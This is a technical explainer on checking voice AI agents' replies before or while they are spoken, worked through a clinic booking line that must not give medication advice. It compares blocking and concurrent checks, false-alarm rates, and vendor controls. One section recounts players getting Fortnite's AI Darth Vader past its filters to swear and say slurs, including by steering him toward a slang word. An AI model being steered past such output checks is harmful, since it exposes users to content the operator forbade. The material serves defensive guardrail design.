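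GPT-5.2 was barely better than no check at all, since a check that never triggered would have scored 0.44 on this test. That check would also have been right 77% of the time, slightly more often than the trained model (76%), so accuracy reveals little when most messages are harmless. GPT-5.2 might do better with a carefully written prompt, since Lakara and colleagues had another language model write its prompt. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a large model will understand a business's boundaries from a description.

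### How many triggers are right

Off-topic questions made up 23% of the bank's test set, and about half of the messages in Uber's main comparison needed to be blocked. The share of violations on the clinic's phone line should be far smaller, because the prompt already prevents most of them. At the same error rates, a larger share of the check's triggers would therefore be false alarms.

Suppose the agent gives 10,000 replies, of which 50 break the rule. The check triggers on 95% of the replies that break the rule and 1% of the harmless ones.

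| | Check triggers | Check passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 replies that break the rule | about 47 | about 3 |
| 9,950 harmless replies | about 100 | about 9,850 |

About 47 of the check's roughly 147 triggers are correct, a precision of roughly 32%. The other two thirds are false alarms, even though the check is wrong on only about one reply in a hundred.

For the same reason, published precision figures can't be applied directly to a phone line. In testing, Uber's best configuration had 96.3% precision and 95.3% recall, and it raised false alarms on 3.6% of legitimate messages. On the clinic's 10,000 replies, the same recall and false-alarm rate would produce about 48 catches and 358 false alarms, a precision of about 12%. Uber reports a false-alarm rate below 1% in actual use, which is closer to the example in the table. Improving the agent's prompt lowers the check's precision further, because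 fewer replies break the rule. If only ten replies in 10,000 broke it, the check would catch nine or ten of them and still raise about 100 false alarms.

Uniphore advises developers to favor recall over precision because a false alarm only means that the agent "deflects a legitimate request with a clarifying message". This argument is reasonable for checks on the caller's words, which is where Uniphore applies it. The check would catch nearly all the bad questions, and callers would have to rephrase a harmless one in about 100 of 10,000 turns.

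When a check flags a reply, the effect on the caller depends on what the trigger does. CX Agent Studio offers three outcomes. "Say exactly" plays a fixed sentence, so a caller who asked whether Thursday is free might hear that the agent can't help with that, and would probably ask again. "Handoff to an agent" passes control to another agent, which could arrange a transfer to a nurse, but about two-thirds of those handoffs would be unnecessary. "Generate a response" has a model write a new reply under separate instructions. This could answer the caller properly, but takes longer, and the new reply could also break the rule.

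When a topic check is triggered, ElevenLabs ends the call by default. The customer can choose to have the agent try again instead, but only if the agent waits for the check's result before speaking, and the call still ends if three retries fail. If each harmless reply has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a booking call with 20 harmless replies has a 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18%, chance of at least one. Under the default setting, that share of calls would be cut off although the agent had done nothing wrong, and the caller would hear only a dropped line. Uniphore's argument fails here, and the clinic would do better to raise the threshold and accept a few more missed violations, or to choose a gentler outcome than ending the call.

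It could also help to run a fast check on every reply and have a slower judge review only the 147 or so that trigger it. Fewer than 2% of replies would then wait for the judge. If the judge confirmed 95% of the real violations and dismissed 90% of the false alarms, about 45 correct triggers and ten false ones would remain. That assumes the two checks make different mistakes, which is doubtful if both wrongly flag refusals that name the drug. Pal and colleagues tried a related arrangement, in which a language model judged only the messages that a similarity search couldn't settle. The arrangement was accurate, but they chose a single judge because two systems were more work to maintain.

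## Checking text before it is turned into speech

The clinic's software can block or change a flagged reply only before the caller hears it. A cascade produces the reply as text first, so the software can discard "Two should be fine" and send a fixed refusal to the synthesizer instead. If a reply includes another patient's phone number, the software can delete the digits and keep the rest of the sentence.

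Software can edit text only before passing it on. Amazon Web Services' *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) describes two modes for checking replies in Bedrock, its service for running language models. In the default, synchronous mode, Bedrock holds each portion of a reply until the checks finish. In asynchronous mode, it passes the text on immediately, checks it in the background, and blocks only what follows a violation. Bedrock can't mask sensitive information, such as a phone number, in asynchronous mode, presumably because the text would already be on its way to the user.

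On a phone line, the synchronous mode works as a blocking check, so the caller hears speech only after it has passed the check. The asynchronous mode works as a concurrent check, which runs while the agent is speaking and can only cut the agent off.

A fast cascade starts synthesizing speech before the model has finished writing, so the check has to run on an unfinished reply. The designer has to decide how much text to collect before each check. The main options are to wait for the whole reply, check each sentence, check overlapping windows of text, or score every token.

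### Holding the whole reply

The simplest procedure is to collect the model's full reply, check it once, and send either the reply or a replacement to the synthesizer. OpenAI's guardrails library does this unless the developer turns streaming on, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends it for "compliance-critical scenarios". NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to language-model applications, also holds the whole reply by default.

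Uniphore says the added delay is one to three seconds. Much of that is the time the model needs to finish writing, so longer replies cause longer delays. The clinic can reduce the delay by telling the agent to answer in one or two sentences, which is also good practice on the phone.

Checking the whole reply before it is spoken covers everything the caller would hear, so a violation gets through only if the check misclassifies it. The drawbacks are that the caller has to wait and that one bad sentence blocks the entire reply, including the acceptable sentences.

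The clinic doesn't have to hold every reply in full. Uniphore checks the caller's words while the language model works on its answer, and holds the answer only until that check finishes. The clinic could use the result to decide how to handle the reply. If the caller asked about ibuprofen, the software would hold the whole answer, but if the caller asked about opening hours, it would release each sentence once that sentence had been checked. The weakness is that the model might give medical advice in answer to a harmless question, and that advice would be checked only one sentence at a time.

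### Checking sentence by sentence

To check text sentence by sentence, the software collects words until a sentence ends, checks it, sends it to the synthesizer and starts on the next. The caller starts hearing speech once the first sentence has been generated and checked. Software that finds sentence endings only by looking for periods will split "Dr. Lee" in two.

The check needs the earlier sentences as well as the newest one. The caller's question matters even more than it does when checking a whole reply, because the agent's first sentence may be just "Yes" in answer to "Can I take two?"

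Even with the full context, this method has trouble with sentences that become advice only in combination. Suppose the agent says, "Your notes list ibuprofen, 400 milligrams. You can go back to that." The first sentence states a fact from the record, and the second turns it into a recommendation. By the time the check rejects the second sentence, the software has already released the first, and the caller can infer the recommendation from it.

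*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to check replies this way. The software holds the newest sentence in a buffer while SentGuard judges the user's request and the reply so far, and the main model writes the next sentence in the meantime. SentGuard was trained on replies cut off partway as well as complete ones. On one benchmark, it flagged 83% of unsafe replies at the first sentence, while a version trained only on complete replies flagged 54%. A check trained only on complete replies is therefore likely to react late if a supplier uses it on half-finished ones.

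Across five benchmarks of harmful text, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe replies at some point. GPT-5.5, which had no special training for the task, wrongly flagged between 7% and 29% of safe replies, depending on the benchmark. Yu and colleagues count sentences from the start of the reply, not from the first harmful one, so the 90.5% figure doesn't measure how often a harmful sentence would have been spoken.

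Checking each sentence also makes a false alarm more likely. The 18% chance of a false alarm in a call with 20 replies assumed one verdict per reply. If each reply has three sentences and each verdict has the same 1% error rate, the call has 60 verdicts and the chance rises to 1 − 0.99<sup>60</sup>, or about 45%. This assumes independent errors, and the true figure is probably lower because successive checks cover much of the same text. Still, a threshold that works for whole replies may block too much when the clinic applies it to every sentence.

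### Checking overlapping windows

NeMo Guardrails can also check a reply in fixed-length chunks, as NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* explains. The toolkit collects tokens until a chunk is full, runs the check, and keeps the most recent tokens as context for the next chunk. The sample configuration uses 200-token chunks with 50 tokens of context. The overlap lets the check detect a violation that starts near the end of one chunk and finishes in the next.

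Checking each chunk together with the last 50 tokens of the previous one misses violations whose parts lie too far apart. If the agent names ibuprofen early in one chunk and says "two of those" in the next, those 50 tokens may not include the drug's name, which leaves it unclear what "two of those" refers to.

These settings suit text on a screen better than speech. Two hundred tokens is roughly 150 English words, or nearly a minute of talking. A booking agent's reply will seldom be that long, so the first chunk would usually be the entire reply. Even the smaller chunk that NVIDIA mentions, 128 tokens, takes more than half a minute to speak. For the agent to start talking promptly after a check, the clinic would need chunks of perhaps ten or twenty tokens, which are about as long as sentences but end at arbitrary points. Uniphore points out that frequent checks also send many requests to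 the guardrail service.

Another setting, `stream_first`, determines whether the check blocks anything. The sample configuration turns it on, so the toolkit sends each token onward immediately and checks it afterward. A business that copies the sample therefore gets a concurrent check. NVIDIA warns that "the objectionable text might have already been sent to the user" and leaves the application to handle the consequences. The sample also runs NVIDIA's topic-control model only on the user's messages. Replies go through a content-safety model, which is unlikely to flag an ordinary dose of ibuprofen.

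### Scoring every token

A token-level check scores the reply after each token and stops it when the score crosses a threshold. This adds almost no delay. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports times of 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision for several such checks.

The first few tokens of a reply reveal little about the rest. A reply that starts with "Two" might continue with "appointments are free on Thursday" or, if the caller asked about a dose, "should be fine". Blocking the reply at that point would be a guess, but waiting for more text may let the caller hear the dosage advice.

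Earlier token-level checks learned to recognize when a reply has become unsafe. Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard to estimate how harmful a reply is likely to become. For the training data, they cut replies off at many points and had four language models each write four continuations of every fragment. Another model scored all 16 results for harm, and StreamGuard was trained to predict the average. The fragment "For an adult, the usual" contains no dose, but a check trained this way on the clinic's rule could give it a high score because most continuations would include one.

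The team tested StreamGuard on 813 unsafe replies and counted an alarm as on time if it came by the end of the first offending sentence.

| Model (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

StreamGuard also wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless replies in a test designed to provoke false alarms. When the researchers trained it on the worst of the 16 continuations instead of the average, it caught 95.1% of the unsafe replies on time, but the false-alarm rate rose to 6.8%.

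If every word goes straight to the synthesizer, a check that flags a sentence only at its end is too late to block it. It makes sense to score each token as it is generated but hold the text until the sentence is complete. A cascade that works this way would have the verdict within milliseconds of the last word, before any of the sentence is sent to the synthesizer.

Scoring partial text is somewhat less accurate than scoring complete replies. On six benchmarks of model replies, the version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete replies had an average F1 of 83.6, compared with 80.4 for the token-level version of the same size. StreamGuard averaged 81.9.

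Both research teams tested their checks only on text. This hardly matters in a cascade, where the check also runs on text. A bigger limitation is that the benchmarks cover general harms, such as help with crimes, and not a business's own topic rules. The clinic's supplier would have to retrain either model on examples of medical advice before it could catch "Two should be fine".

### A three-sentence reply, millisecond by millisecond

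Suppose the agent has changed the caller's booking and the language model writes this reply:

> I've moved you to Thursday at ten. The doctor will look at your knee then. Until then, two ibuprofen should be fine.

In this example, the model writes 40 tokens a second and each sentence has ten tokens, so it finishes a sentence every 250 milliseconds. A check takes 100 milliseconds, close to the median that Pal and colleagues measured at Uber. The synthesizer takes another 100 milliseconds to produce its first sound, and each sentence takes 2.5 seconds to speak. Only the last sentence breaks the rule. If a check fails, the software replaces the sentence with a fixed offer to put the caller through to a nurse.

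Time is measured from when the model begins to write, because earlier steps, such as detecting the end of the caller's turn, take equally long under both methods.

| Time in ms | Whole reply held | Checked by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | Model finishes sentence 1 | Model finishes sentence 1, and its check starts |
| 350 | | Sentence 1 passes and goes to the synthesizer |
| 450 | | Caller starts to hear sentence 1 |
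| 500 | Model finishes sentence 2 | Model finishes sentence 2, and its check starts |
| 600 | | Sentence 2 passes |
| 750 | Model finishes sentence 3, and the only check starts | Model finishes sentence 3, and its check starts |
| 850 | The reply fails | Sentence 3 fails |
| 950 | Caller starts to hear the offer of a nurse | Caller is still listening to sentence 1 |
| 5,450 | | Caller starts to hear the offer of a nurse |

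Without any check, the agent would start speaking at 350 milliseconds. Checking sentence by sentence delays the start by 100 milliseconds, and holding the whole reply to check it delays the start by 600. The difference grows with longer replies. At 40 tokens a second, a 120-token reply takes three seconds to write, the upper end of Uniphore's estimate. An agent that checks by sentence would still start speaking at 450 milliseconds if its first sentence were the same length as before.

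The type of check also affects what the caller hears. With whole-reply checking, she hears only the offer of a nurse, and isn't told that the agent has already moved her appointment to Thursday. A model could write a new reply that includes the appointment change, but that would take longer. With sentence-level checking, she hears about the change first, then the offer of a nurse in place of the dose.

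Only the first sentence's check delays the agent's speech, because models write much faster than people or synthesizers talk. The check on the third sentence finishes 4.6 seconds before the caller is due to hear it. If each check took 600 milliseconds, as Uniphore reports for larger models, the agent would start speaking at 950 milliseconds, but the later checks would still finish seconds before their sentences were due. The clinic could therefore use a fast check for the first sentence and a slower, more accurate one for the rest.

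Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated replies that averaged 160 tokens and were checked in 16 pieces, with each check taking 36 milliseconds. Pausing the main model for every check added 576 milliseconds. Letting it keep writing during the checks added only 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens a second, because only the final check ran after the model had finished writing. At 320 tokens a second, the model sometimes had to wait for a check, and the added delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

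Text is generated faster than it can be spoken, which also helps concurrent checks. If the software started speaking at 350 milliseconds and checked the whole reply in the background, the check would flag the dose at 850 milliseconds, and the software could cancel the third sentence long before speaking it. On a screen, the user might have read the dose by then. On a phone line, a concurrent check risks being too late only when the problem comes at the beginning of a reply, as in "Two should be fine. Shall I keep Thursday at ten?"

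### ElevenLabs' two modes

ElevenLabs lets its customers choose a blocking or streaming check for each rule. In blocking mode, the agent waits for the verdict before it speaks, which typically adds 200 to 500 milliseconds. In streaming mode, the default, the check runs while the agent speaks. This adds no delay, but a little audio, often less than half a second, can play before the check cuts it off. Only blocking mode reliably stops a bad reply "before delivery", although ElevenLabs promises this for its checks in general in its product overview.

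Half a second of speech is about one or two words. If the reply begins "You could take two", the caller hears only "You could" before the line goes dead, but if it begins "Two should be fine", she hears the dose. The clinic could reduce this risk by having the agent begin with a few neutral words, like the connectives Liu and colleagues used to cover a delay.

Retries are available only in blocking mode, so in streaming mode a violation always ends the call. For a retry, ElevenLabs removes the blocked reply from the conversation and gives the model a written instruction. The default instruction is to apologize and ask whether the caller would like to know something else. The agent can also be instructed to transfer the call, so the clinic could send the ibuprofen question to a nurse. If the blocked reply were left in the conversation, the model might refer back to a dose that the caller never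 heard.

Retries can be slow because each one requires generating and checking another reply. If the original reply and all three retries fail, the checks alone take between 0.8 and 2 seconds. ElevenLabs also charges for both steps of each retry.

ElevenLabs recommends streaming mode for voice agents and blocking mode for text agents. It says that blocking adds delay and, especially with retries, "can behave less predictably on voice". It doesn't explain why, but a caller may well start talking during an unexpected silence, and the agent would then have to handle the caller's new words and its own second attempt together. Streaming also suits voice because speech is slow. ElevenLabs notes that a caller usually hears only a fragment of a forbidden reply before the check finishes, whereas a text user may see all of it.

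The clinic has good reason to ignore this advice for its rule on medical advice. The forbidden part of an answer about doses can be its first word, and hanging up on a patient is a harsh response to what may be a false alarm. Avoiding both problems seems worth a few hundred milliseconds of extra delay on every reply. ElevenLabs tells customers who use blocking on voice to test it thoroughly, or to have the check end the call until they trust the retries. The clinic should test thoroughly, because the second option would bring back the dropped calls.

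Streaming mode doesn't suit minor rules either. An agent that chats about football wastes a little time, but cutting off the caller would be worse. The clinic can leave the rule against off-topic chat to the prompt.

### Darth Vader in *Fortnite*

A system can have a text stage and still say forbidden things to the public. On May 16, 2025, Epic Games added Darth Vader to its video game *Fortnite* as a character players could recruit and talk to through voice chat. He spoke with an AI version of the late James Earl Jones's voice. Within hours he had sworn in one clip and appeared to use an anti-gay slur in another, according to Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*.

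Epic Games' *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025) names two models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5. Kotaku reported that Gemini generated the responses and ElevenLabs created the audio. According to Epic's FAQ, cited in the news report *Fortnite players can speak with Darth Vader*, recordings of the players' voices went directly to Gemini. The system was therefore a split design, in which Gemini took in audio and produced text, rather than a classic cascade. Epic Games (2026) explicitly describes a successor feature as a split design of this kind. Vader's lines existed as text before players heard them, so Epic could have checked them as a clinic can in a cascade.

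An Epic representative told Game File that the team had also "built system instructions and filters" to prevent responses that broke its community rules or could harm players. Someone who examined the game's AI code found bans on sexual language, politics and several other subjects.

In the first incident, a streamer put a swear word into a question about food. Vader repeated the word and added, "such vulgarity does not become you". A word list would have caught that reply, but a language model asked whether it was offensive might have let it through, because Vader was scolding the streamer.

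Epic changed the system within 30 minutes and said "this shouldn't happen again", according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. But Kotaku reported that after Epic removed the expletives, players found other ways around the character's safeguards and got him to say slurs. Epic said that in one such clip Vader was responding to a prompt about "carcinogens", which suggests that the player had steered him toward a British slang word for cigarettes. Epic said it had fixed that response too.

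Epic hasn't said whether its filters checked each line before it was synthesized, or what they were meant to catch. The filters may have missed the words, or Epic may have had no blocking check that covered them. Either way, the text stage gave Epic a chance to block the words, but it still needed a check that caught them. The failure rate wouldn't apply to a clinic, because many players were trying to make Vader misbehave, while most patients only want an appointment.

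Epic's response to persistent players is still worth copying. If a player repeatedly tried to make Vader break his rules, he eventually left the player's squad, and the player couldn't recruit him again that session. A clinic could likewise answer a first violation with a refusal or a transfer, and hang up only on callers who keep trying.

The successor feature, which lets developers create their own talking characters, still produces each reply as text before it is voiced. Epic Games now runs its own models to turn players' audio into text replies, which ElevenLabs voices. Epic has also added "safety layers and filters on top of the model". Players can still report a character that says something it shouldn't, and Epic then receives a text log of the conversation to improve its safeguards.

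## Watching the transcript while a speech-to-speech model talks

Epic could have checked Vader's lines before players heard them because they existed as text first. A speech-to-speech model produces sound directly, so the clinic has no finished text to approve. OpenAI's speech-to-speech services do return a model transcript with the audio, and the usual control is software that checks this transcript as it arrives and cuts the agent off if it finds a violation. This prevents the caller from hearing the forbidden words only if the text arrives far enough ahead of the sound.

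### The Agents SDK

OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, the Agents SDK, includes a check of this kind for the Realtime API. According to OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, the toolkit runs a business's checks each time the transcript grows by 100 characters, and again when the transcript is complete. A check can be any function that takes the text and reports whether it breaks a rule, so the clinic could use a word list, a classifier or a language model. OpenAI's sample check looks for the name "Dom" anywhere in the text, so it would also stop an agent from saying "Dominic".

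When a check triggers, the toolkit interrupts the reply and notifies the clinic's software. It also sends the model a message explaining the violation so it can correct its behavior. The clinic can write this explanation, called a policy hint, for each check. If it doesn't, OpenAI sends the name of the check instead. A hint such as "Don't give doses. Offer to transfer the caller to a nurse" would help the model much more than a name such as "output_check_2".

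The interruption doesn't always silence the agent at once. Over WebRTC, a protocol browsers use for live audio, the connection clears any audio still waiting to play. Over a WebSocket, a more general type of connection, the clinic's own software has to stop the playback, or the caller will keep hearing the remaining audio.

The clinic should also save the transcript as it arrives. An interrupted reply doesn't keep a final transcript, so the toolkit's own history may lack the sentence the clinic wants to review.

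OpenAI's *Guide* to the Python version says the checks run periodically, not on every word, to avoid performance problems. Businesses can change the interval between checks or have the toolkit check only the complete transcript. OpenAI expects the default to work fairly well because speaking a reply usually takes longer than generating its transcript. The check can therefore often cut off a bad reply before the user hears the bad part. How often it succeeds depends on where in the reply the bad part comes.

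### How much the caller hears

The caller starts to hear a forbidden phrase when playback reaches it, and stops when the agent falls silent. The amount of forbidden speech she hears, in seconds, is therefore:

> heard = max(0, time of verdict + time to stop − time the phrase is heard)

The time to stop is the delay between the verdict and silence. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the agent stopped before it reached the phrase, so the formula returns zero. If the result is longer than the phrase, the listener hears the whole phrase.

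Suppose the model generates 60 characters of transcript a second and the agent speaks 15. Generation and playback start together, a check takes 0.5 seconds, and stopping the agent takes another 0.1. The clinic uses the default interval, and the agent gives this reply:

> I've moved you to Thursday at ten. The doctor will see you then. For your knee, two ibuprofen should be fine.

The advice starts after 80 characters, so the caller would start hearing it at 5.33 seconds. The transcript reaches 100 characters at 1.67 seconds, the verdict comes at 2.17 seconds, and the agent stops speaking at 2.27 seconds, having said only "I've moved you to Thursday at ten."

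The first 100 characters end with "two ibuprofen should", which a cautious check might let pass. The complete reply has 109 characters, so the final check would still silence the agent at 2.42 seconds, almost three seconds before it would speak the advice.

Now suppose the agent puts the advice near the beginning:

> Thursday it is, and two ibuprofen should be fine until then, as long as you take them with food. Please bring your insurance card.

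The advice starts after 20 characters, so the caller hears it from 1.33 seconds. The agent again falls silent at 2.27 seconds, so she hears 0.93 seconds of forbidden speech, just enough for "two ibuprofen". She hears the dose but not the warning to take it with food, so cutting off medical advice late can be worse than letting the agent finish.

With these settings, the caller hears at least the start of any forbidden phrase that begins within the first 34 characters. If the clinic checks every 50 characters instead, the agent falls silent at 1.43 seconds and the caller hears only a tenth of a second of the advice. Checking more often also causes more false alarms. A 130-character reply would get three checks instead of two. At the 1% error rate assumed earlier, the chance of at least one false alarm in a call with 20 such replies rises from about 33% to 45%. Each false alarm stops the agent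 mid-sentence, which is annoying but much better than a dropped call.

More frequent checks can't protect the start of a reply, because checking and stopping the agent takes 0.6 seconds, in which it says nine characters. If the whole reply is "Two should be fine.", the final check runs after about a third of a second, and the caller still hears "Two should be". A neutral opening would help, as with ElevenLabs' streaming checks.

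### GPT-Live's transcript and its corrections

OpenAI first offered GPT-Live in ChatGPT and made it available to developers on September 10, 2026 (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). GPT-Live returns transcripts of both the caller and the agent. The clinic's server can read them during a phone call by opening a sideband connection, a second connection through which it observes and steers the live session. The call's audio continues over the first connection.

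The text arrives in fragments such as "What is", each with approximate start and end times. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* says that a fragment may hold only part of a sentence, that delivery can be uneven, and that no transcript event marks the end of a turn. The clinic's supplier therefore has to decide when there is enough text to check. For light checks, OpenAI suggests a small model, such as GPT-5.6 Luna with low reasoning effort.

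LiveKit's software library lets a business configure questions that a model answers whenever a chosen transcript event occurs, so the clinic may not need to run the check itself. The clinic could ask whether the agent has told the caller to take a medicine. The clinic's software would still have to act on the answer.

OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* describes what that software can do. Its firmest control is over tools. The clinic's application runs its own booking tool, so it can block a change to an appointment until a check has passed, and keep it blocked if the check fails or takes too long. If a caller asks to move another patient's appointment, the application blocks the change and tells the agent to explain why it can't help. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* advises developers to verify both the booking record and the spoken reply in such a case, because an agent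 can refuse aloud while the change still goes through.

Blocking a tool prevents an action but doesn't control what the agent says. The agent can recommend two ibuprofen without using a tool. An airline's software could block an unauthorized refund after its agent had already promised one, and Air Canada lost its case because of a promise.

The server can redirect the speech by sending a corrective instruction of up to 500 tokens, which can interrupt the agent mid-sentence. OpenAI's sample begins "Stop speaking immediately" and tells the model to refuse briefly and wait. The clinic could add an offer to transfer the caller to a nurse. The clinic should write the instruction in advance and not paste in the caller's words, because the model would receive those words with the same authority as the clinic's own instructions.

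According to OpenAI's developer reference page *Fork WebSocket*, a correction stays in the conversation history even after GPT-Live condenses that history, and it goes to the backend with later requests. "Refuse the caller's question about ibuprofen" is therefore safer than "refuse the last request", which the model might later apply to a booking request.

The model may not follow the correction, just as it may not follow the clinic's original prompt. GPT-Live acknowledges the instruction at about the time it should have reached the model, but this doesn't show that the agent has stopped, and the model may start speaking before it has used the whole instruction.

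If the clinic must be certain that the agent is silent, the clinic has to mute it. OpenAI tells companies to drop the agent's audio in the caller's app or in a media relay, a server that the call's audio passes through, and to discard any queued audio before resuming playback. The clinic can't control a patient's telephone, so it needs a relay. If its phone line connects straight to OpenAI, it has nowhere to mute the agent. GPT-Live's mute command mutes the caller, so a developer who used it by mistake would leave the agent talking and unable to hear the patient's objections.

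The reference page lists a newer command that partly fills this gap. The server can send a recording of up to 30 seconds, which interrupts the model and plays to the caller instead. The command works over the sideband connection, so the clinic could cut in with "I can't help with that on this line, but I can put you through to a nurse." A recording guarantees the wording, which a corrective instruction can't. However, GPT-Live discards anything the caller says while the recording plays, such as "yes, please." It also rejects corrective instructions until the recording ends. The clinic should then tell the model what the caller heard, so that the agent doesn't repeat the offer.

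No command can withdraw speech the caller has already heard. The agent can only follow it with a correction, for example by asking her to disregard the dose and speak to a nurse.

### When the text comes no faster than the speech

The check caught the advice at character 80 because the model generated text four times as fast as the agent spoke it. If the model instead generated text at speaking pace, 15 characters a second, and nothing else changed, the transcript would take 6.67 seconds to reach 100 characters, and the agent would fall silent at 7.27 seconds.

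| Where the advice starts | Heard at 60 characters generated a second | Heard at 15 characters generated a second |
|---|---|---|
| After 80 characters | 0 seconds | 1.93 seconds |
| After 20 characters | 0.93 seconds | 5.93 seconds |

At speaking pace, the caller hears all of the advice in both replies. In the first reply, 1.93 seconds is just long enough to say "two ibuprofen should be fine."

Checking more often helps less than before. Even if a check ran on every fragment and triggered as soon as it received "two ibuprofen", the agent would say "two ibuprofen should" before it stopped. The check can keep the caller from hearing the phrase only if it predicts the violation from earlier words, as Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard to do.

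The turn-based Realtime API appears to generate speech well ahead of playback. OpenAI starts its optional timer for prompting a silent caller when the model has finished the reply and the length of the reply's audio has also elapsed. This would be an odd way to calculate the start time if generation and playback normally ended together.

A full-duplex model has less room to generate speech ahead of playback, because what it should say next depends on what the caller is doing at that moment. If GPT-Live generated ten seconds of speech in advance and the caller interrupted after two, the rest would be useless. OpenAI's descriptions of the system fit this reasoning. Uberti and Malkani write that a live system has to deliver every frame of audio on schedule, and that they minimized buffering throughout. OpenAI's *Connect a server to GPT-Live* tells developers to supply the caller's audio continuously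 at its recorded pace, because sending a whole file at once doesn't simulate a live microphone.

GPT-Live therefore probably generates speech at close to speaking pace, although OpenAI doesn't say so outright. It could still run slightly ahead of playback, since OpenAI notes in its migration guide that the server can finish generating while the caller's player still has a second of audio queued. If the transcript also ran one second ahead, the caller in the first example would hear 0.93 seconds of advice instead of 1.93, or "two ibuprofen" instead of the full sentence.

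OpenAI publishes no typical figure for this lead, so the clinic's supplier should measure it. The timestamps on the fragments can't be used for this, because they mark positions in the session, not when the caller heard the words. The supplier could log when each fragment arrives, record the same call from an ordinary telephone, and compare the two. If the lead is shorter than the time needed to check and stop a reply, the remaining option is to hold the audio until the reply passes the check.

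### Checking the caller's question first

The clinic could also check what the caller says before the model answers. In the Realtime API, a developer can leave turn detection on but switch off automatic replies. The service then detects when the caller has finished speaking but waits for the developer's software to request a reply.

LiteLLM, a proxy that sits between a company's application and its model provider, uses this setting. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes the procedure:

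1. When the call connects, LiteLLM switches off automatic replies.
2. It forwards the caller's audio to OpenAI, which detects the end of her turn and transcribes it.
3. LiteLLM checks the transcript against a list of blocked words.
4. If the transcript passes, LiteLLM requests a reply. If it fails, LiteLLM has the service speak a warning instead.

This is a blocking check for the question about ibuprofen. The model never starts a forbidden answer, so the caller hears no part of one. The sample warning needs rewriting because its mention of the keyword and of content blocked by the system would puzzle a patient who had only asked about her knee.

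Turning off automatic replies delays every answer, because the model has to wait for the caller's transcript and then for the check. A speech-to-speech model works from the audio and doesn't otherwise need a transcript. OpenAI produces one with a separate recognition model that runs alongside the reply, so with automatic replies on, the transcript may arrive after the reply has begun. If transcription took 300 milliseconds and the check 100, even the answer to "Is Thursday free?" would start 400 milliseconds later. The clinic would lose much of the speed that may have been its reason for choosing a speech-to-speech model.

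The check also uses a transcript of the question rather than the audio that the voice model processes. OpenAI calls the caller's transcript a rough guide, because the recognition model may interpret the audio differently from the voice model. If the recognition model garbles "ibuprofen", a word list will let the question through, even though the voice model may interpret the word correctly.

The model may also answer a blocked question later in the call. According to LiteLLM, the model never processes a blocked instruction, but the caller's audio has already reached OpenAI's session, and LiteLLM doesn't mention deleting it. If the caller responds to the warning with "So is that all right, then?", her reply contains nothing to block, but the model may still have her question about ibuprofen and take the reply to refer to it. The clinic's supplier should test this case and delete the blocked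 turn from the conversation if necessary.

Only LiteLLM's own content filter supports this type of check by default, although developers can adapt a custom one. If a business selects an unsupported filter, LiteLLM logs an error and starts anyway, without the check. Calls would then sound normal until somebody asked about a dose. The clinic can check for this by phoning the agent after every configuration change and asking a forbidden question.

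This method suits turn-based models. GPT-Live controls when it speaks, and OpenAI tells developers who migrate from the Realtime API to remove their manual triggers for replies. According to a comment in LiveKit's library code, GPT-Live also transcribes the caller with more delay than its own speech, so the text of an answer may appear before the question. A check on the caller's words can still block tools or prompt a correction in GPT-Live, but it can't hold back the first words of the answer.

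With either kind of model, the clinic still needs a check on the replies to catch unrequested advice.

### OpenAI's own monitoring

OpenAI runs its own checks on what users say and what GPT-Live generates during a conversation, according to the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). If these checks detect potentially unsafe content, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message or display support resources as text. In higher-risk cases, it can also end the conversation.

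OpenAI also has to work with incomplete text. Uberti and Malkani explain that parts of its safety infrastructure are still built for separate turns, which GPT-Live doesn't produce. A server infers the turns from partial transcripts and timing, and the newest message's text, and even the speaker it's attributed to, can change as more speech arrives. Finalizing a message too early fragments the record, while waiting delays everything that depends on the message.

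These safeguards cover OpenAI's own categories of harm. OpenAI tested the models on subjects such as sexual content and emotional reliance, using prompts chosen because the previous voice models had handled them badly. GPT-Live generally did as well or better. The first of the two models, GPT-Live-1, scored lower than its predecessor on emotional reliance (0.82 compared with 0.88), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Testers also looked for problems with self-harm, impersonation and scams.

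A model could get a perfect score on all of these and still tell the clinic's caller to take two ibuprofen. The card also doesn't describe any way for a business to add its own rules.

The clinic has to plan for OpenAI's monitoring, which could intervene in its calls. If a patient booking an appointment mentions thoughts of suicide, the clinic may want the agent to transfer her to a nurse at once, but OpenAI's safeguards might play their own message or, if they rate the risk high enough, end the session. OpenAI wrote the card for the launch in ChatGPT, where users, unlike telephone callers, have a screen that can show written resources. The clinic's phone system should therefore transfer the caller to a person whenever a session ends unexpectedly.

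## Transcribing the agent's audio and holding it until it passes

If the transcript arrives too late to check the agent's speech as it plays, the clinic can hold the audio back until it has been checked. Its software buffers the audio, gets text for each stretch of speech, checks the text, and then plays or discards the audio. This is the strictest control over a speech-to-speech model, because the caller hears only audio that has passed. It is also slow, and it fails if the text doesn't match the audio.

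### OpenAI's procedure for GPT-Live

OpenAI recommends concurrent checks for most applications, but it also describes a procedure for developers who need to check speech before playback. Suppose the caller asks about ibuprofen and GPT-Live answers, "Two should be fine. Shall I keep Thursday at ten?" On the clinic's line, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The clinic's media relay receives the model's audio and stores it instead of passing it to the caller.
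2. Software in the relay finds pauses in the audio and cuts it into segments.
3. The relay waits for the transcript of each segment and runs the topic check on it.
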